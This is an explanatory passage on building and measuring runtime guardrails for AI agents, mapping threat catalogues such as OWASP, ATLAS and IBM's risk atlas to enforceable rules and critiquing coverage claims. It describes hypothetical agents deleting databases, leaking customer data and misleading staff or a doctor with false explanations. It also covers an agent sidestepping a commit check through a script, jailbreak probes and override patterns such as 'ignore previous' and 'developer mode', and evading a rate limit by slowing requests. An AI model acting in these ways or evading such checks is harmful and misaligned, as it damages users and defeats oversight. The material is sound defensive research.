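The rubric is an untested proposal by one independent researcher. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and leaves their validation to future work. The paper gives no evidence that two teams would rate the same requirement alike, or that highly rated rules prevent more harm. It also gives no weights or passing score. For now, the rubric is most useful as a list of questions for a team to answer before writing a rule.

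### Tool misuse and human trust, by scenario

ASI02 (tool misuse) and ASI09 (human-agent trust exploitation) are probably the two OWASP entries that look furthest apart on enforceability, but both names are too broad to rate. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* attributes tool misuse to unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers who use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to exploit people's trust and obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals.

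The table applies Koch's criteria to three invented scenarios for each entry. The ratings are the author's judgements, not Koch's. A "high" rating always favours a runtime rule, so a high rating for reversibility means the harm is hard to undo.

| Scenario | Timing | Observability | Determinacy | Judgement | Reversibility | Evidence | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI02: the agent deletes a production database | high | high | high | high | high | high | block |
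| ASI02: the agent reads the customer list and posts it to a public channel | high | medium | high | high | high | high | block, if the host records what the agent reads |
| ASI02: told to "clear out old accounts", the agent closes some that the manager wanted to keep | medium | low | low | low | medium | medium | constrain by design, review |
| ASI09: an urgent message from the agent persuades a clerk to pay a supplier's new bank account | high | high | high | high | high | high | escalate to a second approver |
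| ASI09: a clerk approves 60 requests in five minutes | medium | high | medium | medium | medium | medium | detect, slow down approvals |
| ASI09: a false explanation persuades a doctor to change a dose, which she writes on a paper chart | high | low | low | low | high | low | constrain by design, review |

The deleted database resembles the destructive uses of legitimate tools that Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe under ASI02, with Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as their example. A team can list its production databases in advance, and the guardrail receives the command before it runs. The customer list rates almost as highly, but only because the two-state monitor described earlier records what the agent has read. Without that record, the customer list's observability would drop to low.

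The agent closed the accounts because it misunderstood the manager. It used the right tool with valid arguments, and nothing in the call shows that she meant test accounts. The team could still require a person to confirm any request to close more than 20 accounts. That narrower rule would rate highly on the four criteria for whether a rule could work, although timing and reversibility would stay at medium. The manager might notice the misunderstanding when she saw the list, even though the guardrail could not detect it.

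ASI09 has a similar spread, even though it concerns what happens in a person's mind. The payment to a new account is blockable because a guardrail can detect that the account number has changed and hold the payment until a colleague phones the supplier, whatever the clerk's reason for approving it. Palo Alto Networks' wording points towards such a rule because it mentions approvals, which software can record and delay. The rule enforces a procedure but still depends on people to carry it out properly, and the colleague might not actually make the call.

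A clerk who approves sixty requests in five minutes spends an average of five seconds on each. This strongly suggests that the clerk has stopped reading, though some requests may need only a glance. A guardrail could impose a short wait or alert a supervisor, but neither measure would prove that the clerk understood the next request.

The doctor's case is the most serious. She reads the explanation, believes it and changes the dose on paper, so the agent makes no tool call that a guardrail could refuse. A filter could check the explanation for obvious errors, but it would need medical facts about the patient that it may not have. The hospital has to rely mostly on other measures, such as an interface that shows the underlying test results, a pharmacist's check and regular review of changed doses.

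Adding up the ratings would hide this seriousness. With two points for each "high" and one for each "medium", the closed accounts would score 3 out of 12 and the doctor's dose 4, even though staff can reopen an account the next morning and a wrong dose can kill a patient. When an entry rates low on the four criteria for whether a rule could work, the team should look for another control, and do so quickly if the entry rates high on timing and reversibility.

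### A test for whole lists

Rating scenarios takes time, and a team may first want to know which catalogues are worth mining for runtime rules. A quick test is to take a few entries from each list and ask whether each one names:

- an actor whose behaviour matters
- an event that happens at a particular time
- a place where a monitor could observe the event
- a condition that separates a violation from normal use

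IBM's AI Risk Atlas, whose entries Bagehorn and colleagues print, shows how much the answers can vary within one list. The entry "Prompt injection attack" names an event, the manipulation of a prompt, and a place to look for it. It only implies an attacker, and its condition, "unexpected output", is so vague that a team would have to define it.

"Impact on jobs" concerns people who lose work after AI is widely adopted. No single company's agent causes that, and no tool call marks when it happens. "Lack of system transparency" describes missing documentation, which is a fault even when the system is off.

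"Non-disclosure" is the risk that content is not clearly marked as AI-generated. It is among the easiest entries to enforce because a guardrail can add a notice to every outgoing message, just as an edit automaton inserts an action.

The table below extends the test to the other lists. The judgements are the author's own. They rest on a handful of entries chosen to show each list's range, so they can't be used to estimate percentages. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers its risks from other lists, and its row is a judgement of the collection as a whole. The entries for the two management standards are objectives of the kind Koch derives from such texts.

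| List | Entries considered | Actor | Event | Place to observe it | Violation condition | Value as a source of runtime rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | prompt injection; poisoning of an agent's tools | yes, the attacker | yes | partly | partly | high, once the team adds conditions |
| OWASP agent list | ASI02; ASI05 (unexpected code execution); ASI09 | yes, usually the agent | mostly | mostly | partly | high for tool calls, mixed for human trust |
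| OWASP LLM list | prompt injection; excessive agency; misinformation | partly | partly | mostly | rarely | mixed |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | prompt injection; non-disclosure; job loss; missing documentation | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | rarely | mixed, with a wide range |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | the collection as a whole | varies | varies | varies | rarely | low to mixed, better for finding neglected risks |
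| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "ensure access is authorized and auditable" | the organisation | no | no | no | low, better for assigning duties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "assess impacts on affected parties" | the organisation | no | no | no | low, better for assigning duties |

ATLAS does well because an attack technique is an action. But the attacker takes that action, usually where the company can't observe it. Someone who builds a poisoned tool on a home computer leaves no trace in the company's logs until an agent loads the tool. So the team has to translate the attacker's action into something its own system will do or receive.

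In the OWASP LLM list, excessive agency is a condition of the system rather than an event. An agent with too many permissions has them even while idle, so a guardrail that waits for an action will detect the problem late, if at all. Software can still compare the agent's permissions with those its job requires before anyone switches it on. An entry marked "no" under "event" therefore can't be checked at runtime, but it may still be possible to automate a check before deployment.

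A catalogue's own categories are a poor guide to which risks a guardrail can detect or block. IBM lists over-reliance under "output", alongside toxic text and harmful code. A filter can examine text for toxicity, but over-reliance happens when a person accepts an answer that is probably wrong, and a filter can't detect that decision. A team that assigned every "output" risk to its guardrail engineers would give them several problems they couldn't solve.

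Violation conditions are the weakest part of every list. This is partly deliberate, because a general catalogue can't specify what counts as normal in each company. A team can often supply the condition itself, as with the production databases. Misinformation is much harder because the condition is that a statement is false, and for many statements the guardrail has nothing reliable to check against.

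The test also partly measures wording, so a team should not discard a list because of a low rating. "Ensure access is authorized and auditable" doesn't specify an event or where to observe it, but Koch considers scoped authorisation and logging among the norms that translate relatively well into technical controls. A team that knows its own systems could probably write the first access rules in an afternoon. "Assess impacts on affected parties" looks just as vague, but people would still have to do the assessment however the entry was reworded.

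## How much of a written list can be enforced

Several research groups have tried to turn whole documents of written rules into machine checks and have counted how many rules could be converted. They worked from instructions for coding agents, laws and standards, and customer-service policies, not threat catalogues. Unlike a policy, which already states what somebody wants, a catalogue entry such as "tool misuse" leaves a team to write the scenario, the condition and the decision. The percentages below therefore can't be applied to OWASP's ten agent entries or to ATLAS, but they do show where attempts to turn written rules into checks tend to fail.

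### Instructions for coding agents

Many software projects contain a file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that tells a coding agent how to work on the project. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 84 such files from 64 popular GitHub projects. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and classified 1,361 (64%) as policies, which told the agent to do or avoid something. The rest described the project.

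The models then sorted the policies by what a machine would have to observe to check them. The last column of the table gives the share that were complete as written, meaning they named every command, path or pattern a check would need.

| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example | Complete as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" | not assessed |
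| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let" | 42% |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly" | about 18% |
| Several events in order, or the path of some data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" | 5% |

(The 18% is derived from the paper's other figures.)

83% of the policies concern something that software could observe, but that doesn't mean anybody could write a check from the policy's wording alone. For example, a monitor with a little memory could enforce "run the full test suite before committing". In Koch's rubric, this policy is observable but not yet determinate, because the wording doesn't specify which command runs the tests.

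Of the 1,127 observable policies, only 26.4% were complete. Another 64.2% needed facts about the project, such as the test command, and 9.4% depended on the current task, as with "Do not update dependencies without approval". The share of all policies that could become fixed rules exactly as written is therefore:

- Complete policies: 0.264 × 1,127 ≈ 298
- Share of all policies: 298 ÷ 1,361 ≈ 22%

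Most of these 298 policies are about file contents, like the preference for `const`. A linter, a program that checks code for style and simple errors, can enforce them before anyone merges the code, so they hardly need a runtime guardrail. Only about 80 policies, or 6% of the total, are both complete and about an action the operating system could block.

If a team filled in every missing project fact, the share of policies that could become fixed rules could in principle rise from 22% to about 75%. Some facts are easy to supply. A developer who knows the project can provide the test command in a minute, and the rule is then as fixed as any other. But 75% is probably too optimistic, because other facts are harder to supply. For example, one recurring pattern in the files is "update docs when behavior changes", and a program can easily detect that a file changed but not that the software now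 behaves differently.

The sample is also biased towards enforceable instructions, because coding agents work through commands and files, which leave clear traces. A purchasing agent's instructions might deal more with fairness or tone. Models assigned most of the labels, and people reviewed 100 of them and agreed with them all. If those 100 were representative, the true error rate is unlikely to exceed 3%. But the reviewers were shown the models' labels, and people tend to be more likely to accept a plausible label than to choose it themselves.

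Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, distinguishes instructions that lack detail from failures to follow instructions. Sharma argues that if an instruction is too ambiguous to turn into a check, no software can enforce it reliably until its author clarifies it. ContextCov therefore tries to enforce only the instructions that are clear enough. It blocks forbidden commands, searches code for forbidden patterns and checks dependencies between parts of a program.

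None of the three methods covers one instruction in Microsoft's VS Code, a popular code editor. It forbids developers to change another component through its storage keys and requires them to use a proper interface instead. Whether code breaks this rule depends on its purpose, so ContextCov uses a language model to judge and issues a warning instead of a block. On 300 coding tasks from 12 projects, the agent complied with 88.3% of the constraints under ContextCov and 67.0% under a prompt-only baseline. These figures don't measure compliance with instructions that never became constraints.

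### Actions that a tool-call check misses

Even a complete rule can fail if the guardrail checks it in the wrong place. Suppose a project forbids the agent to commit code (save a version in the project's history) before the tests pass, and a guardrail searches each tool call for `git commit`. The agent writes the command into a script, `release.sh`. When it later runs the script, the guardrail finds no match because the call contains only the script's name. The agent may not have intended to evade the rule, since programmers routinely use scripts like this.

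A guardrail that reads the script when the agent writes it can miss what happens if the script calls or downloads a second program. ActPlane instead enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every new process, file access and network connection. The agent's process carries a label that every process it starts inherits, so when the script starts `git`, the kernel can trace it back to the agent.

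The rule for this example, in a project written in Go, would kill any `git commit` by the agent unless `go test` has passed since the last change to a source file, because earlier test runs don't cover that change. ActPlane also returns an explanation, such as a reminder to run the tests, so the agent can correct itself.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules in five simulated runs each. In two runs per rule, the agent obeyed, sometimes in a way that resembled a violation. In the other three, it broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. A language model judged the outcomes, and people reviewed some of its judgements.

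| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The tool-call systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane's explanations mattered as much as its position. Without them, it detected nearly as many violations, but the agent usually failed to comply after a refusal.

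ActPlane still wrongly stopped nearly one compliant run in four, almost always because a model had translated the policy into a rule that was too broad. Rules that were too narrow made it miss violations. When Zheng and colleagues showed the translating model the 28 uncorrected violations and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them. This shows the rules are easy to repair, but the team didn't test the revised rules on new violations.

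A policy can count as enforceable even if its rule only notifies the agent it governs. A coding agent turned all 607 policies about events into valid ActPlane rules for about three cents each. Of the clauses in those rules, 66% only notify the governed agent, 29% block an action and 5% kill the process. Many of the policies tell the agent to do something, such as regenerate a file after a change, and a reminder is a natural way to handle them.

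In a separate test on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, an agent without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. With rules that a model wrote from each task's description, ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely by itself. The result is good, but the benchmark's tasks ask for something with an unsafe side effect, so their descriptions often identified the files or commands to protect, which a threat catalogue does not do. ActPlane missed harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, and changes inside services such as a database, because its kernel rules could not detect them.

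### Laws and standards

Legal texts and standards need more conversion than a coding agent's instructions before a machine can enforce them. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that extracts rules from such documents. A language model reads each passage and fills in fixed fields for the actor, hazard, conditions, exceptions and requirement. After the software merges duplicates, a model decides whether each rule is testable, meaning it has an objective pass or fail, and what evidence would show whether the rule was met.

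| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (parts) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, version 2 | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule, an American law on health data | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |

The paper gives a total of 427 unique rules, but these four rows add up to 385. The table seems to be missing a document, since the text mentions a fifth set of 42 rules, which is exactly the difference. Of those 385 rules, 239 (62%) are testable, and 45 (12%) are testable from the AI system's inputs and outputs.

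Most testable rules are therefore unsuited to a filter on prompts and answers. The pipeline also accepts evidence from logs, configuration files, code repositories, access records and attestations (signed statements that something is true). Under the EU AI Act, for example, providers that want to use sensitive personal data to detect bias must first verify and document that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. An auditor can read this document, but a guardrail on the finished system has no action to block, because the provider made the decision months earlier.

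The gap is clearest in Microsoft's standard, where three quarters of the rules are testable but only 5% are testable from inputs and outputs. For HIPAA the figure is 40%, probably because it regulates particular uses and disclosures of data. A disclosure happens at a definite moment, so a machine can check the text before it is sent.

The last column is only a rough guide to what a guardrail could block, because the pipeline does not identify which of its rules are blockable. The column might be too low, since an access rule that a tester checks in the records could also run when somebody requests a file. But some outputs reveal a violation only when compared with others, so it might also be too high.

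The labels for the EU text are also not very reliable. When compared with human annotators' labels, the pipeline's testability labels scored 0.55 out of 1 (±0.20) on the EU text and 0.71 to 0.76 on the other three documents. These scores are identical to the share of passages in which the pipeline found any rule, so missed passages may have been counted as wrong labels. Either way, the estimate that a third of the EU rules are testable comes from a tool that had trouble with about half of the passages.

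Datla and colleagues turned three of the HIPAA rules into output checks. The rules limit the use of health information to permitted purposes, ban the use of genetic information in insurance underwriting, and require disclosure of payments for marketing. On 60 prompts, the share of answers that a language model judged to break a rule fell from 34% to 5%. The checks also worked on most prompts that disguised the request or split it into several parts. So a well-chosen legal rule can make a useful guardrail, but three rules out of 77 are too few to show how well the rest would work.

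### Compiling one sentence

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) shows what it takes to compile a single policy sentence that is well suited to enforcement. One rule in its test policy for in-car voice assistants says that an agent that switches on the air conditioning must also close any window open more than 20%.

A language model first classifies the sentence as an automatic action and identifies its trigger, the tool `set_air_conditioning`. In a second pass, the model fills in five parts, using the names and arguments of the car's real tools:

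| Part | In the window rule |
|---|---|
| Where to get the facts | `get_vehicle_window_positions` |
| Which fields to check | every field of the form `window_*_position` |
| Comparison | greater than |
| Threshold | 20 |
| Action owed | `open_close_window`, with the window's name and position 0 |

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the two rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The agent proposes only to switch on the air conditioning. The proposal triggers the rule, so ordinary software checks whether each window is more than 20% open. Both front windows are, so the software returns the proposal to the agent with the two missing calls to close them written out.

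The software checks the state the car would be in after the proposed actions. If the agent had proposed switching on the air conditioning and opening every window to 50%, all four windows would have failed the check, even though two were nearly closed at the time. Once the agent adds actions to close the windows, their simulated positions drop to 0 and the proposal passes.

The rule's trigger, threshold and remedy come from the policy sentence, and the car provides a tool that reads window positions. If the policy had said "keep the cabin comfortable", the threshold would be missing. The software also couldn't check window positions against the rule if the car didn't report them. When the compiler can't match a required action to a real tool, it drops the executable form and keeps the rule only as advice.

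Even the compiled rule can let a violation through. The agent gets a limited number of revisions, and in the algorithm that Bouchekir and colleagues print, if the draft still breaks a rule, the agent revises it one last time and goes ahead without another check. A team that needed a guarantee would have to refuse the action at that point instead.

In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the system completed 53.3% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 50.0% for the organisers' baseline, a difference of one task. It completed 80.0% in at least one attempt, compared with 66.7% for the baseline. It used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the baseline and took about 19 seconds per turn instead of three.

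The system did best on tasks that tested whether the agent would invent facts or abilities, because software can check whether an identifier appeared in an earlier result. It did worst on ambiguous requests, because software can confirm that the agent asked a question and received a "yes" but can't determine whether the agent should have asked. Bouchekir and colleagues also note that the checks do nothing when no compiled rule covers the task, so they want to compile more of the policy.

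### Clauses lost in translation

Losses in translation are harder to notice across a whole document than in one sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two criteria for a translation. Coverage means every relevant requirement in the text appears in the formal policy, and faithfulness means the original text justifies every formal rule. A translation can fail either criterion even when all its rules load without errors.

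A rule's scope is easy to lose because people often put it in a heading. Sharma describes an instruction file that says "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing". A compiler that reads only that line would impose the testing tool on the whole project. ContextCov avoids this by attaching the headings to each line before interpreting it. Datla and colleagues report similar problems with legal texts, including dropped qualifiers, confused exceptions, and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall".

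Sometimes a policy is translated correctly but the enforcement software can't express it. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) loaded translated access policies into the Policy Machine, NIST's reference software for such rules. The software can't check conditions, so 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) applied all the time when they should have applied only in certain circumstances. The Policy Machine still gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because the expected answers came from the same compiled rules. The test could find faults in the enforcement, but it couldn't detect conditions that had already been lost.

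*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured the losses in two complete policies, written for the airline and retail customer service agents in a public benchmark. A language model reads each policy five times and proposes rules. Software then discards or repairs rules that can't work, merges duplicates and keeps the rules that win a majority vote. The airline policy produced 79 candidates and 10 final rules, and the retail policy produced 53 candidates and 5 final rules. Most of the reduction is harmless, since 42 of the airline candidates and 45 of the retail candidates were duplicates from the repeated readings.

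The discarded rules show why a model's translation should be checked before it is enforced. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. Some candidate rules blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first step. In a separate experiment without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

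Rules that pass those checks can still be wrong. In a policy for a telephone company, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company wants to send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those that had gone well.

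Another, subtler error came from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", which became a rule that blocks every use of the flight-change tool on a basic economy booking. Another clause lets these customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, and they upgrade through the same tool, so the rule blocked some legitimate upgrades. A reviewer who compared the rule only with its source sentence would probably have approved it, because the exception was elsewhere in the document. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contained the same mistake.

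The final rules still greatly reduced policy violations. The share of the airline agent's changes to records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made about a third as many changes with the rules, partly because the guardrail refused 226 attempts, but it did not complete fewer tasks. In retail, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no clear change in completed tasks.

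Similar rules interfered more with the work of other agents. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for an agent that works in Slack, and the rules compiled from it let the agent message or fetch only what the user had named. The rules stopped every attack in the test, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because much of its work was following up on things it had read. A company would be unlikely to keep such rules for long, even if it could enforce them.

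The compiler's omissions are harder to count. It proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Some of the other sections may contain nothing to enforce, but the retail results show that the compiler missed at least two enforceable clauses. One limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item.

Yu and colleagues nearly missed violations of the two clauses because the separate, hand-written rules they used to measure violations didn't enforce those clauses properly either. By that measure, the retail agent broke the policy in only 3.3% of its changes. The researchers then had another model review a sample of 160 calls from the airline and retail tests, and checked its disagreements with the hand-written rules against the records. They found three violations that the rules had overlooked. After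 they added the two clauses to the measuring rules, the retail agent's rate for the same recorded conversations rose to 6.9%.

The agent's behaviour had not changed. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under the two clauses missing from the guardrail. Until the review, those clauses were not enforced and violations of them were not counted, so the dashboard of a company in the same position would have understated violations. Even the corrected rate covers only the clauses written into the measuring rules.

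## Whether a mapped entry is a covered entry

A company can misjudge its coverage of a threat catalogue much as Yu and colleagues first misjudged the retail agent, by counting only the problems it has written rules for. Vendors and security teams use the word "coverage" for at least three different counts:

- Entry coverage is the share of a catalogue's entries that have at least one rule.
- Scenario coverage is the share of a team's scenarios that have a recorded disposition, such as block, escalate, review or accept.
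- Tested coverage is the share of scenarios whose control has passed a test.

Suppose the team behind the purchasing agent has written four scenarios for tool misuse (ASI02).

| Scenario | Disposition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders from a supplier outside the approved list | block | passed |
| The agent sends the same order twice after a timeout | block | failed, because the second order had a new number |
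| The agent splits a large order to stay below the approval limit | escalate | not yet run |
| The agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 | none | none |

ASI02 has at least one rule, so its entry coverage is 100%. Three of its four scenarios have a disposition (75%), and one has a control that passed a test (25%). If the other nine entries on OWASP's agent list had the same figures, the company could truthfully claim to cover ten out of ten, as Microsoft does for its toolkit, even though only a quarter of the scenarios would have a control that passed a test.

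Scenario coverage and tested coverage also depend on which scenarios the team writes down. If the team deleted the one about the chairs, scenario coverage would rise from 75% to 100% and tested coverage from 25% to 33%, without any change to the agent. Both figures are therefore hard to interpret without the list of scenarios.

Controls that aren't software can also be tested. The company could test the quarterly audit of supplier rankings by adding deliberately biased rankings to the sample and checking whether the auditors find them. An accepted risk may have no control to test, so tested coverage will usually stay below 100% even in a well-run company.

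### Four endpoints and 17 probes

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested which defences remove which problems on OWASP's 2025 LLM list. The targets were four small programs that imitate a chatbot's endpoint, the web address that receives its requests. They contain no language model and mostly echo the prompt. They differ only in their defences:

- No defences: the endpoint reveals its system prompt and planted secrets on request.
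- Refusal filter only: it refuses any request that matches one of eight text patterns, such as "ignore previous".
- Budget limits only: it caps the length of an answer at 4,096 tokens, offers a single model, and rejects anything beyond five requests per second from one internet address.
- Full stack: it combines the filter and the limits, requires a login to see the list of tools, and removes credentials and personal data from prompts and answers.

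A scanner ran 17 probes against each endpoint ten times. A probe is one attack template, such as a request to repeat the system prompt word for word. A probe can produce several findings because the scanner tries it at several addresses and records each vulnerable response.

| Entry | Probes | Findings with no defences | Refusal filter only | Budget limits only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
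| Prompt injection (jailbreaks) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The ten runs gave identical counts for every endpoint. These programs always return the same response to the same request, so repeating the runs adds almost no evidence.

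Budget limits have zeros for four of the five entries and the filter for only two, but the zeros alone don't show that budget limits are the better single defence. Budget limits are applied without checking what a prompt asks for, so their zeros can't be the result of detecting a jailbreak.

### Zeros that don't mean a closed entry

The rate limit produced most of those zeros by accident. The scanner sends all its probes from one internet address, and a disclosure probe takes several requests. The endpoint rejected the later requests before it had leaked anything, so the scanner recorded no leak. The endpoint also rejected jailbreak and system-prompt probes that happened to follow a burst of other requests.

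Maiorano noticed this because the method includes writing down the expected result for each entry on each endpoint before the first run. Of the 20 predictions, 17 were right. The three wrong predictions were that jailbreaks, disclosure and system prompt leakage would get past the budget limits. A team testing its own guardrail could also write down its predictions first, since an unexpected pass may have nothing to do with the control under test.

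An attacker can get around the rate limit by slowing down. In a separate test with 60 attack prompts, Maiorano kept the requests below five per second, and the budget limits blocked none of them, including 12 attempts at disclosure. When requests were sent at full speed, the same limits had appeared to block at least 98%. A company that relied on the zero result for disclosure could reopen the leak by raising the rate limit for a large customer.

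The three probes for excessive agency looked for an open list of tools at addresses such as `/tools` and `/functions`, and for tools with side effects, such as one that sends email. The full stack passed because it requires a login. An assistant that only needs to read email but can also delete it has excessive permissions, yet it would also pass if its tool list were behind a login. The test reduced a broad entry to a check for missing authentication, and readers can't tell this from a table that reports "excessive agency: 0 findings".

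The results omit the other five entries on the list because testing these endpoints could not reveal those risks. Maiorano explains where each would have to be addressed.

| Entry not tested | Where a control would have to work |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | the inventory of components and the registries that supply them |
| Data and model poisoning | the pipeline that prepares training data |
| Improper output handling | the programs that receive the model's answer |
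| Vector and embedding weaknesses | the index from which the system retrieves documents |
| Misinformation | a judgement about whether the answer is true |

More probes against the same endpoints wouldn't help. Testing improper output handling, for example, would require a target that passes the model's answer to another program, such as one that builds database queries. The full stack therefore has no findings for five entries and no result at all for the other five.

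The refusal filter blocked all six jailbreak probes, but even that result is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general. Its eight patterns look for several of the same well-known tricks that the probes use, such as asking the model to enter "developer mode". The separate test of 60 prompts included 20 jailbreaks, and the filter blocked only four. If the six probes had been a fair sample, blocking all of them would have made a miss rate above 39% unlikely (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), but the filter missed 80% of the larger set. Rewording the attacks lowered its block rate by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for system-prompt leaks. The block rate for budget limits did not drop because they had not blocked the original wording either.

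A single total would have hidden most of this. The scanner also looks for ordinary web faults, and with those included the count falls from 78 findings with no defences to 37 with the full stack. All 37 came from the conventional checks, and most were false alarms in which the scanner flagged the refusal message as a successful attack. A manager who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that half the problems remained.

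The experiment is small, with 17 probes compared with 100 to 520 in several published benchmarks. It also has only one author and uses a proprietary scanner. Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full stack's defences and found the same block rates as with the filter alone. That result is doubtful, because a refusal counted only if it contained the words "cannot help with that" or came with an error code, and a real model may refuse in other words. The block rates could therefore be quite different in a real product. The rate-limit finding is more solid, because the effect follows from how the endpoint works and disappeared when the requests slowed down.

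### The precedent of MITRE ATT&CK

Conventional security teams have argued about coverage for longer. MITRE ATT&CK, the older counterpart of ATLAS, catalogues attacks on ordinary computers and networks, and vendors tag their detection rules with its technique numbers. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of three commercial products that look for signs of attack on laptops and servers, and compared their tags with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK.

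| Rules included | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tagged rules | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Medium risk and above | no risk score | 43% | 42% |
| High risk and above | no risk score | 25% | 26% |

These figures all measure entry coverage. Vendors assign the risk scores, and analysts tend to give low-scoring rules less attention, so about half of the coverage in Splunk and Elastic comes from rules that a busy analyst might not follow up.

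Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read the descriptions of all 53 to find out why, and found more than one reason for some of them. For 21, no effective detection method was available, often by MITRE's own account. Thirteen targeted systems other than the computers that these products monitor, and eight took place on other companies' platforms. For example, an attacker who studies a company's staff on social media leaves nothing to detect on the company's laptops. To reach 100% coverage, a vendor would have to add rules that raise many false alarms or rarely work.

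The tags are also inconsistent. The study found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label, and only one threat had identical labels across products. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost the same rule for suspicious use of `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic tagged it as a way for an attacker to control a machine and Splunk tagged it as a way to steal data. Two companies with nearly identical protection could therefore fill in different boxes on their coverage maps.

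Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining an attack but a poor measure of what a product can detect. Staff at a firm that assesses cyber risk told them that customers had read 90% coverage as "90% secure". OWASP discourages claims of full coverage for its web list, and MITRE similarly warns users in its guidance not to treat the techniques as a bingo card or assume that detecting one method of carrying out a technique is enough. One MITRE employee argued that the inconsistent labels might be a good thing, since they reflect different ways to detect an attack. That is reasonable for an analyst investigating an incident, but inconsistent labels make coverage percentages hard to compare.

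The rules in the study date from October 2022, and more recent figures from companies' own systems are lower. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports on a study by the vendor CardinalOps of hundreds of SIEMs, the systems that collect a company's logs and run detection rules on them. The logs contained enough information to detect more than 90% of ATT&CK techniques, but the systems detected only 21%. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire, for reasons such as a missing field in the log. SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, the short codes that identify files, which those logs don't contain. A rule that ran this search would add to entry coverage even though it could never find a match.

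### Counting methods of attack

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, proposes a more detailed count that divides each technique into "implementations", the distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use the scripting tool PowerShell, edit the system's registry directly or type a command. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, whereas an ordinary coverage map would mark the whole technique as covered.

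Feffer also rates the quality of each signal. A robust signal is hard for an attacker to avoid, and a precise one rarely appears in normal work. A rule that looks for one file name may be very precise, but an attacker can defeat it by renaming the file. A rule that watches for something every attacker must do is robust, but it is imprecise if administrators do the same thing all day. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call a technique "ambiguous" when the usual data isn't enough to tell whether the person behind it meant harm. Many agent actions are ambiguous in the same way. For example, an email to an outsider may be a leak or an ordinary reply.

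An implementation is close to what this reference calls a scenario, but it comes from a shared catalogue and not from one team, which makes the denominator harder to manipulate. However, the center's calculator works from the text of the rules and doesn't launch attacks, so it presumably can't detect whether a company still collects the logs a rule needs.

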